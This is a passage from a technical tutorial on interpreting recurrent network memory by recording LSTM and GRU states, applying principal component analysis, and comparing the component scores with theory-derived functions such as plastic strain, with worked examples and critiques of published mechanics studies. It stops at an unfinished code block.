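# Interpreting the memory of recurrent networks with principal component analysis and known functions

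## What a recurrent network remembers and why it is hard to read

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a vector of numbers, called its state, from each step to the next. Such networks are useful when the right output depends on what came earlier, such as when predicting the next word of a sentence, the level of a river after weeks of rain, or the force in a metal bar that was previously bent. The state holds everything the network keeps about the past. But the network learns how to compute these numbers during training, and no designer assigns them a meaning, so it may predict very well while the people who trained it cannot tell what it stores.

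One way to find out what a recurrent network remembers is to record its state while it runs, reduce the recording to a few time series with principal component analysis, and compare those series with functions known from theory, such as the permanent strain of a metal or an exponential decay. A close match may indicate that the network has learned the same description as the theory, but the strength of this evidence depends on what the state is and how the network computes it.

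### How the state changes from step to step

In the plainest design the network receives an input vector $x_t$ at step $t$ and combines it with the hidden state $h_{t-1}$ left over from the step before:

$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b), \qquad y_t = V h_t + b_y$$

Here $y_t$ is the output, $W$, $U$ and $V$ are weight matrices learned in training, and $b$ and $b_y$ are offsets. The function tanh maps every entry to a value between −1 and 1. The network uses the same weights at every step. Ghojogh and Ghodsi (2023), in *Recurrent Neural Networks and Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, describe $h_t$ as a summary of the past sequence. In this equation, an input from fifty steps ago can affect the present output only through what remains of it in $h_{t-1}$.

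A recurrent network often retains little of its old inputs. Each step multiplies the old state by $W$ again. If we ignore the tanh, a small disturbance along an eigenvector of $W$ (a direction that $W$ only stretches or shrinks) changes by a factor of $\lambda^t$ over $t$ steps, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. With $\lambda = 0.9$, about half a percent of the disturbance remains after fifty steps. The same shrinkage weakens the training signal that should teach the network to use old inputs.

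Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's long short-term memory, or LSTM, which they published in 1997, eases this problem with a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, and with gates that regulate what enters and leaves it. In its common form the update reads:

$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \operatorname{sig}(W_i h_{t-1} + U_i x_t + b_i) \\
f_t &= \operatorname{sig}(W_f h_{t-1} + U_f x_t + b_f) \\
o_t &= \operatorname{sig}(W_o h_{t-1} + U_o x_t + b_o) \\
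\tilde{c}_t &= \tanh(W_c h_{t-1} + U_c x_t + b_c) \\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t \\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first three lines compute the input, forget and output gates. The sigmoid function, sig, keeps their entries between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The fourth line computes candidate content from the new input and the previous hidden state. The fifth line adds the old cell state, scaled down by the forget gate, to the candidate, scaled by the input gate, to give the new cell state. The output gate then controls how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state, which goes to the next layer and back into the gates at the next step.

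An entry of the cell state keeps its value while its forget gate is 1 and its input gate is 0. If the forget gate is instead held at 0.9, the entry decays exponentially, losing a tenth of its value at each step. (The 1997 design had no forget gate; Gers and colleagues added it in 2000.) Entries of the hidden state stay between −1 and 1, but those of the cell state have no such bound, so a few units with large values can account for much of the cell state's variation.

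The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a simpler relative with two gates, a reset gate $r_t$ and an update gate $z_t$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
r_t &= \operatorname{sig}(W_r h_{t-1} + U_r x_t + b_r) \\
z_t &= \operatorname{sig}(W_z h_{t-1} + U_z x_t + b_z) \\
\tilde{h}_t &= \tanh(W_h (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + U_h x_t + b_h) \\
h_t &= (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t
\end{aligned}
$$

A gated recurrent unit (GRU) has no separate cell state; its hidden state serves as the memory. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, point out two further differences from the LSTM. The GRU has no output gate, so it exposes its whole state at every step. Its update gate also controls both how much old content it keeps and how much new content it adds, while the LSTM sets these amounts independently. Reading the memory of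 a GRU therefore means recording one vector, while an LSTM requires a choice between two, because its cell state can hold information that a closed output gate keeps out of the hidden state.

### A quantity that no single unit holds

Training gives a recurrent network no reason to store one quantity in each unit, meaning each entry of the state vector. The gates and the output layer work on weighted sums of units, and a weighted sum can recover a quantity from several units as easily as from one. Plotting each unit may therefore not be enough to read the memory.

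Suppose a state with two units stores a quantity $q$, which rises by 0.1 per step, and an unrelated signal $r$. Unit 1 holds $q + r$ and unit 2 holds $q - r$.

| Step | $q$ | $r$ | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Half the sum of the units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
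| 5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Both units fluctuate, and each has a correlation of only about 0.4 with $q$, but half their sum is exactly $q$. Such a weighted sum is called a linear readout, and an encoding that spreads a quantity over many units is called a distributed representation. A real network has dozens or hundreds of units, and the readout weights are not known in advance.

Principal component analysis first finds the direction in state space along which the recorded states vary most. Each subsequent direction is the one along which they vary most among the directions at right angles to all the earlier ones. Projecting the states onto one of these directions gives a time series called the component score. The direction's explained variance is the share of the total variance that lies along it.

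In the example, the first principal component is the difference between the two units. It explains 84 per cent of the variance, and its score follows $r$. The second component is their sum, which explains the other 16 per cent, and its score follows $q$. The analysis separates the two signals this cleanly only because they are uncorrelated over the five steps and enter the state at right angles to each other, and either condition may fail in a real recording.

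### Materials that depend on their past

Most of the worked cases come from the mechanics of materials, where researchers can use theory to work out in advance what a sufficient memory could contain. For example, a paper clip springs back when bent slightly but keeps a new shape when bent further. After that, how hard it pushes against the fingers depends on the earlier bending as well as its present shape.

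A constitutive model is the rule that gives a material's stress (force per unit of area) from its strain (relative change of length), or the reverse. Bakhshan, Farshbaf and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Plasticity*, divide such models into path-independent ones, such as elasticity, and path-dependent ones, such as plasticity, the capacity of a material to deform permanently under a large enough force. A path-dependent model has to carry something forward from the past, and the quantities it carries are its history variables. For the metal of the clip the main one is the plastic strain $\varepsilon^P$, the part of the strain that stays when the load has gone. The stress is then

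$$\sigma = E(\varepsilon - \varepsilon^P)$$

with $\varepsilon$ the total strain and $E$ the stiffness. An evolution equation governs how the history variable changes. In the simplest kind of plasticity, $\varepsilon^P$ stands still while the stress is below a fixed yield stress, and once the stress reaches that limit $\varepsilon^P$ grows just fast enough to hold it there.

If a metal has a stiffness of 1 and a yield stress of 0.6, in arbitrary units, stretching a fresh piece to a strain of 1.0 raises the stress to its limit of 0.6 and leaves a plastic strain of 0.4. When the strain then returns to 0.4, the stress falls to zero, whereas fresh metal at the same strain carries a stress of 0.4. The plastic strain accounts for the whole difference.

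Other materials have a memory that fades. In a stretched polymer, part of the stress fades over time, so exponential decay is the natural candidate for the known function.

A path-dependent model and a recurrent network thus both take in strain, output stress, and pass a memory from one step to the next. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Mechanics* (Koeppe, Selzer and colleagues, 2021), a preprint by researchers in Karlsruhe and Aachen, makes this parallel explicit by grouping plastic strain and a network's cell states under one symbol, as history variables of a general constitutive model. However, a network need not store plastic strain itself. Since $\varepsilon^P = \varepsilon - \sigma/E$, a network that kept the previous strain and stress would have the same information and could predict just as well. It is therefore necessary to inspect a trained network to find out which form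 it uses.

### From Elman's sentences to cell states

Using principal component analysis to read a recurrent network's memory is an old idea. Jeffrey Elman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, studied what he called simple recurrent networks, which feed their hidden units back as an extra input. Elman (1990) describes the result as a dynamic memory. Elman (1991), *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, used principal component analysis to read that memory and cites his 1989 technical report for an earlier use of the method.

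Elman's 1991 network had 70 hidden units and learned to predict the next word in sentences built from 8 nouns, 12 verbs, the word "who" and a full stop. Verbs had to agree with their subjects, sometimes across a relative clause, so the hidden state had to keep "singular" or "plural" while the network read other nouns and verbs. Elman could not plot 70 dimensions, and the interesting dimensions might not line up with individual units. He calls a representation "distributed" when they don't. So he froze the weights, ran the training sentences through the network, saved the hidden state after every word and computed the principal components of those states.

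The second component marked the number of the main subject. Elman compared "boy who boys chase chases boy" with "boys who boys chase chase boy". The two component scores stayed apart through the shared words "who boys chase" and converged at the main verb, after which the subject's number no longer affected the grammar. He plotted components 1 and 11 together to show how deeply clauses were embedded, and this encoding degraded after about three levels. Analysts often stop at the first two or three components and would miss the eleventh. Elman also warned that the picture may be incomplete, because the method is linear and later layers may combine the components nonlinearly.

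Neuroscientists later began to use the same projection routinely on recordings of real neurons and on the recurrent networks they train to model those neurons.

Elman had no formula for the curve that grammatical number ought to trace, and he named his components after inspecting them. Koeppe and colleagues had such formulas. They generated training data from constitutive models with known history variables, trained LSTM and GRU networks on the data, and set the three leading component scores beside those variables, reporting a likeness to plastic strain in one case and to an exponential function in another. (They speak of the "cell state" of a GRU, which is its hidden state.)

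In the preprint, Koeppe, Bamer and colleagues call their work the "first article" to propose a dedicated method of explaining neural networks in mechanics, and present it as a new approach within explainable AI generally. In the journal version of *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Mechanics* (2022), they soften the first claim to "a first proof-of-concept study", but still call the use of principal components to explain cell states novel beyond mechanics. That wider claim looks too strong, because Elman, whom they do not cite, had already applied the same method to the hidden units of a simple recurrent network. The newer element is the comparison with a history variable that theory fixes beforehand, which can fail in a way that a label chosen after the fact cannot.

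The researchers write that if the cell states resemble the evolution of the history variables, then the network "correctly understood the fundamental mechanical problem". They worry about the Clever Hans effect, in which a network gives accurate answers for reasons that have nothing to do with the physics. The effect is named after a horse that seemed to calculate but took its cues from the audience. They accept that accuracy on new data cannot settle whether this is happening, so they rely on the principal components instead. The journal version concludes that the quality of the results and the explainability of the network rule out Clever Hans, which is a strong conclusion to draw from the similarity of two curves.

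### Four questions inside one inference

"Understood" runs together several claims that need different evidence. The two-unit example is enough to pull them apart.

1. Is the quantity present in the state? In the example it is, since half the sum of the units gives $q$ without error. Presence can also be unsurprising. Koeppe and colleagues trained their plasticity network to output plastic strain along with stress, through a final layer that only takes weighted sums, so an accurate network had to make plastic strain linearly readable from its last hidden state.

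2. Does the quantity dominate the variance? Here $q$ explains 16 per cent and the unrelated $r$ explains 84. Explained variance measures how far the state moves along a direction, and a large movement need not matter to the output, nor a small one be negligible.

3. Does the network use it? Principal component analysis works on the recorded states and takes no account of the weights that read them. If the output layer took only the difference of the two units, $q$ would sit in the state and never reach the output directly. Elman saw something close to this: his network kept successive relative clauses apart in its state although the prediction task did not require it. The direct test is an intervention, which changes the state along the chosen direction while the network runs.

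4. Does it follow the known law? The quantity $q$ rises by 0.1 per step, as a counter of steps would, and also as a running total would if the input happened to be constant. On this one recording the two are the same curve. An evolution equation covers inputs that the recording does not contain: plastic strain has to stand still below the yield stress and move once the stress reaches it, whatever the loading.

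## Recording the states and computing the components

To read a network's memory, an analyst first runs the trained network with frozen weights and saves its state vector at every time step. Principal component analysis of the saved states takes a few lines of code, but the choices made before it need more thought because each affects which signals can appear as leading components.

### Which vector to save

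For an LSTM, the first choice is whether to record the cell state or the hidden state. The forget gate carries the cell state forward, so the cell state is the natural one to record when studying what the network remembers. Koeppe and colleagues used it in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Mechanics*. *LSTMVis* (2016) presents a visual tool that can display either state for LSTMs trained on text, and its developers found the cell states easier to work with.

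The hidden state is the better record for studying what the rest of the network receives. In *Non-linear mechanical field reconstruction coupling recurrent neural networks with physics-informed graph neural networks*, Guevara Garban, Chemisky and colleagues (2026) analysed the 64 hidden units of an LSTM that reads the average strain of a metal plate with a hole. A second network takes those units as input and reconstructs the stress at every point of the plate.

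The cell state and hidden state can yield different components. When the output gate is fully open, cell entries of 1, 2 and 5 become hidden entries of 0.76, 0.96 and 1.00, so a quantity that keeps accumulating in the cell state would level off in the hidden state. Changes in the output gate also make the hidden state fluctuate. *Statistics of correlations in nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows, for a simpler class of networks, that activity has a different effective number of dimensions before and after the activation function unless the network is linear. In *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020) compute this number for both the input currents of their units and the tanh of those currents. An LSTM needs both vectors to continue a sequence, so an analyst with no reason to prefer one can analyse each separately.

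### One layer or all of them

When a network has several recurrent layers, each has its own state, and Koeppe and colleagues concatenated the cell states of all layers. Their plasticity network has four LSTM layers of 52 units (the preprint also describes it as a single LSTM, which the journal version corrects), so each time step gives one vector of 208 numbers. This vector captures the whole memory, but it gives more weight to signals that appear in several layers. A signal of variance 1 that appears in all four layers has variance 4 in the concatenated vector, while one that appears in a single layer keeps variance 1. A component may also combine units that no single part of the network uses together, since the output layer receives only the last hidden state. Squaring the entries of a component's direction and summing them within each layer gives that layer's share of the direction, and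 the shares total 1.

Analysing each layer separately makes it clear which layer each component comes from. Pati and Mallikarjunaiah (2025), in *Neural Networks as Physics-Consistent Surrogates*, trained three stacked GRU layers of 64 units to predict the stress in a viscoelastic solid, a material that responds partly at once and partly with a delay. The first component explained 99.8 per cent of the variance in the first layer, 81.1 per cent in the second and 81.9 per cent in the third. Pati and Mallikarjunaiah interpret this as a progression from instantaneous elasticity through intermediate relaxation to long-term memory. The percentages distinguish the first layer from the other two, but they give no reason to place the third further along this progression than the second.

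### Which runs to save

Koeppe and colleagues chose one sequence at random from the test set. The recording covers 208 units over 10,000 time steps, but neighbouring steps are nearly identical, and the sequence contains only five phases of loading and unloading. The components describe how the state moved during those phases. A direction that the network uses only under some other loading has little variance in the recording and will not appear among the leading components.

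Pooling many sequences reduces this problem. *Massively Parallel Imitation Learning of Mouse Forelimb Musculoskeletal Reaching Dynamics* (2025) describes how to do this for a network that controls a simulated limb. Each layer's activations form a three-dimensional array of clips, time steps and 512 units. The researchers stacked the time steps of all the clips into one matrix with 512 columns, computed the components, kept three, and then split the scores back into clips. Each clip then has three time series, measured along the same directions as those of every other clip. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) likewise pools every hidden state that an LSTM visits while reading 1,000 test examples, including Yelp reviews. Longer sequences carry more weight in a pooled matrix, and any padding added to shorter ones should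 be left out.

The matrix also needs enough rows. After centring, $n$ recorded steps can give at most $n-1$ components with nonzero variance, however many units the network has. *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) therefore uses more recorded steps than units, and takes them from the end of each run, after a warm-up. Discarding the warm-up makes sense for studying the network's steady behaviour, because the first steps mostly show the state moving away from its starting value. In a test on fresh metal, the first steps may contain the first yielding, so there is less reason to discard them.

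The states can also be averaged over runs before computing the components. Averaging suits repeated runs with the same input, where the differences between runs are noise. It is riskier when the inputs differ. Guevara Garban and colleagues report components averaged over all their test simulations, which follow different loading paths. If the states themselves are averaged over such paths, a signal that is as often positive as negative tends to cancel. Averaging over 100 independent runs reduces its variance to about a hundredth. Plastic strain in a given direction could therefore vanish. The accumulated plastic strain, which adds up all plastic deformation regardless of direction, would survive because it can only grow. The averaged trajectory may then look simpler than the memory in any single run.

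### Centring and rescaling

Let $X$ be the matrix of recorded states, with one row for each of $n$ time steps and one column for each of $p$ units. Centring subtracts from each column its mean over time. (Subtracting each row's mean over the units is a different operation and an easy mistake when the matrix lies on its side.) Without centring, the first component may do little more than point from the origin to the average state. This follows from the identity

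$$X^\top X = \bar{X}^\top \bar{X} + n\,\mu\mu^\top$$

where $\bar{X}$ is the centred matrix and $\mu$ the vector of column means. If the average state lies far from the origin, the last term dominates.

Centring the states can do harm when the origin matters. In *Attractor-merging Crises and Intermittency in Reservoir Computing*, Kabayama, Komuro and colleagues (2025) studied networks whose recurrent weights stay random while training adjusts only the output layer. Their networks have no offsets, so reversing the signs of the state and the input reverses the sign of the next state. Every attractor (a set of states on which the network settles) therefore has a mirror image on the other side of the origin. The researchers left the states uncentred to preserve this symmetry, so a state $x$ and its mirror image $-x$ have scores of equal size and opposite sign. Centring on the mean of one attractor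 would have placed that attractor around zero and its mirror image far to one side.

In the same study, Kabayama and colleagues compared two settings of a network parameter by computing the component directions at one setting and projecting the trajectories from the other onto those directions. If they had recomputed the directions for each setting, a difference between the plots could have come from the axes as well as from the network.

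Rescaling divides each centred column by its standard deviation, so that every unit has variance 1. In *Principal component analysis*, a review of the method, Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) recommend rescaling when the columns have different units of measurement, and note that the resulting components have no direct relation to those of the unscaled data. *Seven confluence principles*, a statistical study of atomic charges, shows that doubling one variable changes the components of unscaled data but not those of rescaled data.

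The earlier two-unit example shows this effect. Unit 1 held $q + r$, unit 2 held $q - r$, and the two components separated $q$ from $r$ perfectly. Doubling unit 1 leaves the information in the state unchanged, and a later layer could compensate by halving its weight on unit 1. But the first component's share of the variance rises from 84 to 91 per cent, and each score now mixes the two signals, with a correlation of 0.96 with one and 0.28 with the other.

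The units of a hidden state share the same bounds, which is a reason not to rescale them. In a cell state, rescaling keeps a few large units from dominating the first component, but it also raises a unit that barely varies to the same variance as the others, amplifying any noise in it. Koeppe and colleagues centre the cell states and do not rescale the units. Running the analysis both ways shows whether a finding depends on rescaling.

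### From the matrix to the scores

The first component direction is the unit vector $v$ for which the projection $\bar{X}v$ has the largest variance. That variance is $v^\top C v$, where

$$C = \frac{1}{n-1}\,\bar{X}^\top \bar{X}$$

is the covariance matrix of the units. Maximising $v^\top C v$ under the condition $v^\top v = 1$ leads to the equation

$$C v = \lambda v$$

so the direction is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, and the variance along it is the eigenvalue $\lambda$. The component directions follow in descending order of their eigenvalues.

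In practice most software skips the covariance matrix and applies the singular value decomposition to the centred data:

$$\bar{X} = U \Sigma V^\top$$

The columns of $V$ are the component directions. (Statisticians call their entries "loadings", a word that in mechanics already refers to an applied force or strain.) The diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$, and the columns of $U$ are orthogonal vectors of length 1. The component scores are

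$$Z = \bar{X}V = U\Sigma$$

Each column of $Z$ is one time series, ready for comparison with a known function. As Jolliffe and Cadima set out, its variance is the squared singular value divided by $n-1$:

$$\lambda_k = \frac{s_k^2}{n-1}$$

For an array `states` with the dimensions sequences, time steps and units, the whole computation in Python is:

```python
X = states.reshape(-1, states.shape[-1])
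mean = X.mean(axis=0)
U, s, Vt = np.linalg.svd(X - mean, full_matrices=False)
scores = (X - mean) @ Vt.T
explained = s**2 / np.sum(s**2)
```

To project a new recording onto the same directions, one subtracts the old `mean`, not the mean of the new recording.

Shuffling the rows, which are the time steps, would not change the directions or variances of the components, so a component with a large variance can fluctuate quickly or slowly. Koeppe and colleagues write that the highest singular value corresponds to the highest variance "(i.e., frequency)", which is misleading if frequency means speed of fluctuation. In the chaotic networks of *Interactions between Intrinsic and Stimulus-Evoked Activity in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2009), the components with less variance fluctuated faster.

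### Explained variance

In terms of eigenvalues or singular values, the explained variance of direction $k$ is

$$\frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_j \lambda_j} = \frac{s_k^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

Koeppe and colleagues instead divide each singular value by the sum of the singular values, without squaring. They also state that dividing the scores by the square root of the singular values gives the scores unit variance. Both rules would be right for the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, but they define the numbers as singular values of the centred data matrix. Both statements appear in the preprint and the journal version.

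The difference can be large. For singular values of 10, 3 and 1:

| Singular value | Share without squaring | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71% | 91% |
| 3 | 21% | 8% |
| 1 | 7% | 1% |

Leaving out the square can never overstate the first component, because $\sum_j s_j^2$ cannot exceed $s_1 \sum_j s_j$. The error therefore weakens the evidence that one component dominates, and it makes the minor components look more important than they are. The unsquared ratio is legitimate if it is named correctly. *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic, 2017) reports a "fraction of standard deviation explained", which is what a ratio of singular values measures.

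The rescaling rule fails in a similar way. Dividing the three scores by the square roots of their singular values, 10, 3 and 1, leaves variances in the ratio 10 to 3 to 1. Dividing each score by $s_k/\sqrt{n-1}$ gives unit variance. In their case studies, Koeppe and colleagues describe dividing the scores by the singular values, which makes the variances equal. The height of a curve then no longer shows how much its component contributes, so a plot of rescaled scores needs the explained variances beside it.

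Pati and Mallikarjunaiah also print a summary table that disagrees with the percentages above. It gives the first component's "PCA variance" as 0.76, 0.41 and 0.63 for the three layers. Forgetting to square does not explain the difference, because the unsquared ratio for the second layer could not fall below about 0.45 with 64 units.

### How many components to keep

The first $q$ components approximate the recorded states with the smallest squared error possible in $q$ dimensions. The remaining components can still be important, as Elman's eleventh component showed. Jolliffe and Cadima describe a cut-off at 70 per cent of the total variance as common but subjective, and note that researchers often keep only two or three components so that they can plot them. Koeppe and colleagues kept three components.

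The participation ratio measures how many directions the state occupies without a cut-off, and Engelken and colleagues use it to avoid an arbitrary threshold such as 95 per cent. Its definition is

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

If $m$ components share the variance equally and the others have none, the ratio is exactly $m$. If one of those $m$ variances shrinks but stays above zero, the ratio falls to between $m-1$ and $m$, which is why *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a softer version of a matrix's rank. For the singular values 10, 3 and 1, the ratio is 1.20. The variance shares that Pati and Mallikarjunaiah list for their three GRU layers give ratios of about 1.00, 1.47 and 1.44, so this measure also shows the third layer to be no richer than the second.

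One can also compute the participation ratio without finding eigenvalues. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) points out that the numerator is the square of the sum of the covariance matrix's diagonal entries, and the denominator is the sum of the squares of all its entries. When the variances fall off smoothly, the ratio reflects how quickly they fall and does not mark a boundary between signal and noise. If each component has half the variance of the one before, the ratio is 3, yet the first three components leave an eighth of the variance unexplained. The ratio is therefore a useful description of a recording but a poor rule for deciding how many components to keep.

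When comparing components with known functions, it is safer to keep more components than a plot can show, since one that explains little variance may still drive the output. It is also safer to state how many were searched, because searching more components makes a match by chance more likely.

### What decorrelation does and does not do

The component scores of a recording are uncorrelated with one another, but each score isolates one of the network's stored signals only under special conditions. A two-unit example shows how a score can fail to do so.

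Let $a$ and $b$ be two uncorrelated signals, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Signal $a$ enters the state along the direction $(1, 0)$ and signal $b$ along $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$, which is 60 degrees away. The two units then hold

$$x_1 = a + \tfrac{1}{2}b, \qquad x_2 = \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\,b$$

and their covariance matrix is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 0.433 \\ 0.433 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

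Its eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5. The first component direction lies halfway between the directions of the two signals, and the second is at right angles to the first. The scores are

$$z_1 = \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}(a + b), \qquad z_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(a - b)$$

Each score is an equal mix of both signals and has a correlation of 0.71 in size with each of them. Someone who compared $z_1$ with $a$ would find a moderate likeness and might conclude that the network stores $a$ only roughly. In fact the state holds $a$ perfectly, and a linear readout recovers both signals without error:

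$$a = \frac{z_1}{\sqrt{3}} + z_2, \qquad b = \frac{z_1}{\sqrt{3}} - z_2$$

The readout needs both components. The first explains 75 per cent of the variance, so a cut-off at 70 per cent would discard the second and lose half the variance of each signal.

The mixing arises because principal component directions are always perpendicular, while the directions in which a network stores its signals need not be. There is less mixing when one signal is much stronger than the other. If $a$ has variance 4 instead of 1, the first score has a correlation of 0.96 with $a$ and 0.29 with $b$. The first component is therefore most likely to match a known function closely when that function dominates the state. A poor match is only weak evidence that the state lacks the function, which is better tested by fitting a readout to all the components.

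Uncorrelated scores can also depend on each other. Suppose a state passes through five points with a first score of −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and a second score of 1, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 1. The correlation between the two is zero, but the second is exactly half the square of the first, minus 1. The network here stores a single quantity along a curved line, yet the analysis returns two components, with 74 and 26 per cent of the variance, and the participation ratio is 1.62 instead of 1. *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos* explains that the ratio treats the cloud of states as an ellipsoid, so it can greatly overestimate the dimension of a strongly curved cloud. Plotting the second score against the first can reveal such a dependence before the second component is given its own physical meaning.

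The scores of different components are uncorrelated, but one component's scores may still correlate with a delayed copy of another's. For example, a sine wave and a cosine wave are uncorrelated over a full period, yet one is a delayed copy of the other, so two components may follow the same oscillation with a delay between them. When a recording pools several sequences, the scores are uncorrelated over all the sequences together but may be correlated within any one of them.

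### Arbitrary signs and unstable directions

If $v$ is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, so is $-v$. The sign of every component score is therefore arbitrary, and Jolliffe and Cadima warn that it can differ between software packages. In the plasticity study of Koeppe and colleagues, the first component resembles plastic strain with the sign reversed. They note that this does not count against the match, since the output layer's weights can reverse the sign. Agreement in sign is likewise not evidence for a match. The simplest convention is to choose the sign of each component's scores so that their correlation with the known function is positive, and to state this in the report.

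A more serious ambiguity arises when two components have nearly the same variance. If their eigenvalues are exactly equal, any two perpendicular directions in their plane are equally valid components, and numerical details determine which pair the software returns. This would happen in the example above if the two signals, still with equal variance, entered the state at 90 degrees to each other instead of 60. The network would then store the signals without overlap, but the analysis could return any rotation of their two directions.

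When the eigenvalues are close but not equal, the directions exist but small changes in the data can turn them. Suppose that in a second recording the two old scores have the same variances, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, but by chance a covariance of $\delta$ instead of zero. The leading direction then turns by an angle $\varphi$ with

$$\tan 2\varphi = \frac{2\delta}{\lambda_1 - \lambda_2}$$

A chance covariance of 0.05 turns the principal components by 3 degrees when the variances are 1.5 and 0.5, but by 32 degrees when they are 1.05 and 1.00, which is enough to change what the score looks like.

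The plane spanned by the two directions is usually much more stable than either direction alone, provided the next eigenvalue is well below both of theirs. In the networks Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic studied, theory predicts that the average response to a constant input lies in the plane of two known vectors, one from the connection weights and one from the input. They simulated 3,500 units and confirmed that the two leading components lie in that plane, though neither component has to line up with either vector.

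An analyst can check whether the principal directions are stable by computing them separately on two halves of the sequences and measuring the angles between corresponding directions. If two directions differ between the halves but span nearly the same plane in both, the analyst should compare the known function with the best weighted sum of the two scores, not with each score alone.

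## Comparing component scores with known functions

Almost any two smooth curves can look alike on a plot if whoever draws it can choose both scales. Before comparing a component score with a known function, an analyst therefore has to decide which functions to try, which differences to ignore, and how to measure agreement.

### Candidate functions and permitted differences

The analyst should compute each candidate function as a complete time series before plotting the scores. For a network trained on a simulated metal, the analyst can run the reference constitutive model on every test sequence and save its plastic strain. An exponential decay becomes a candidate only when its decay time (the time in which it falls by a factor of $e$) is fixed. Over three of its decay times, an exponential has a correlation of 0.96 with one that decays twice as fast, so a search over decay times will find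 a good match for many fading curves. If theory does not supply the decay time, the analyst can fit it on some sequences and keep the same value for the others.

A score's sign, scale and offset have no meaning in themselves, since the next layer can change them, but the analyst should fix all three once for all sequences. Suppose a network stores the accumulated plastic strain, which grows in both tension and compression. This equals the plastic strain in a test that only stretches the metal, and its negative in a test that only compresses it. If the analyst chooses the sign separately for each sequence, the score will match the plastic strain perfectly in both tests. With one sign for a balanced set of both tests, the correlation between the score and the plastic strain is zero.

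A lag of one time step between a component score and a known function may be legitimate, because software can save the state before or after it reads the current input. Allowing any lag is riskier, because it can make uncorrelated curves match, as a sine and a cosine do when one is shifted by a quarter period. Under cyclic loading, most quantities in the material and the network oscillate with the load, so a search over lags may show only that two curves have the same period.

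Each freedom also makes a chance match more likely. Suppose an unrelated curve passes the chosen threshold, with a given sign, 1 per cent of the time. If the comparisons are independent, comparing three scores with four functions gives an 11 per cent chance of at least one false match, and accepting either sign raises this to 22 per cent. Trying 21 lags for each pair would make a false match almost certain if the lags were also independent. Neighbouring lags of a smooth curve give similar results, so the true probability is lower, but it is hard to calculate.

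One remedy is to divide the acceptable error rate by the number of comparisons, which works even when the comparisons depend on each other. With 12 comparisons and an overall rate of 5 per cent, the threshold for each comparison is about 0.4 per cent. Another remedy is to choose the best component, function and lag on one set of sequences and report the agreement on a different set.

Standard significance tests are misleading here because neighbouring time steps are nearly identical. For example, if each value in two unrelated series is 0.999 times the previous one plus fresh noise, their correlation over 10,000 steps is typically about 0.3 in magnitude, as it would be for ten independent pairs of values. A test that assumes 10,000 independent pairs would treat a correlation of 0.03 as significant. It is safer to use the number of sequences, rather than the number of time steps, as the sample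 size.

### One score and one function

The simplest measure for a score $z$ and a function $q$ is their correlation:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (z_t - \bar z)(q_t - \bar q)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (z_t-\bar z)^2 \, \sum_t (q_t - \bar q)^2}}$$

It ignores scale and offset, and its absolute value ignores sign as well.

A high correlation can hide an important difference. Suppose a metal bar yields in five equal stages, each followed by a pause of the same length, so that its plastic strain rises in steps. A straight ramp with the same start and end has a correlation of 0.995 with this strain, although the ramp rises throughout and the main feature of plastic strain is that it stays constant below the yield stress. Similarly, a straight line has an absolute correlation of 0.99 with an exponential decay over one time constant.

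Plotting the ramp over the staircase shows the problem immediately. Comparing the changes from step to step shows it too, since the ramp changes at every step and the plastic strain changes at only half of them, but taking differences amplifies noise. An overlay is therefore worth drawing even when the correlation is high. However, it gives no number for comparing networks, and two people may judge the same plot differently.

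A low correlation is just as ambiguous. In the earlier example, the state held two signals stored 60 degrees apart, but neither score followed either signal closely.

### One function and several scores

Regression avoids this problem by looking for the function in a weighted sum of the first $k$ scores:

$$\hat q_t = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_j z_{t,j}, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (q_t - \hat q_t)^2}{\sum_t (q_t - \bar q)^2}$$

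An $R^2$ of 1 means a perfect fit. The scores are uncorrelated on the recording used to compute the components, so $R^2$ is the sum of the squared correlations between the function and each score. In the 60-degree example, the two squared correlations are each one half, so $R^2$ is 1.

Adding another score can never lower this $R^2$, even if the score is pure noise. The analyst should therefore fit the weights on some sequences and calculate $R^2$ on others. A random split of the time steps is not enough, because almost every test step would then have a near copy in the fitting set. The component directions and the mean should also come from the fitting sequences. With scores `Z_fit` and `Z_test` and functions `q_fit` and `q_test`, the calculation in Python is:

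```python
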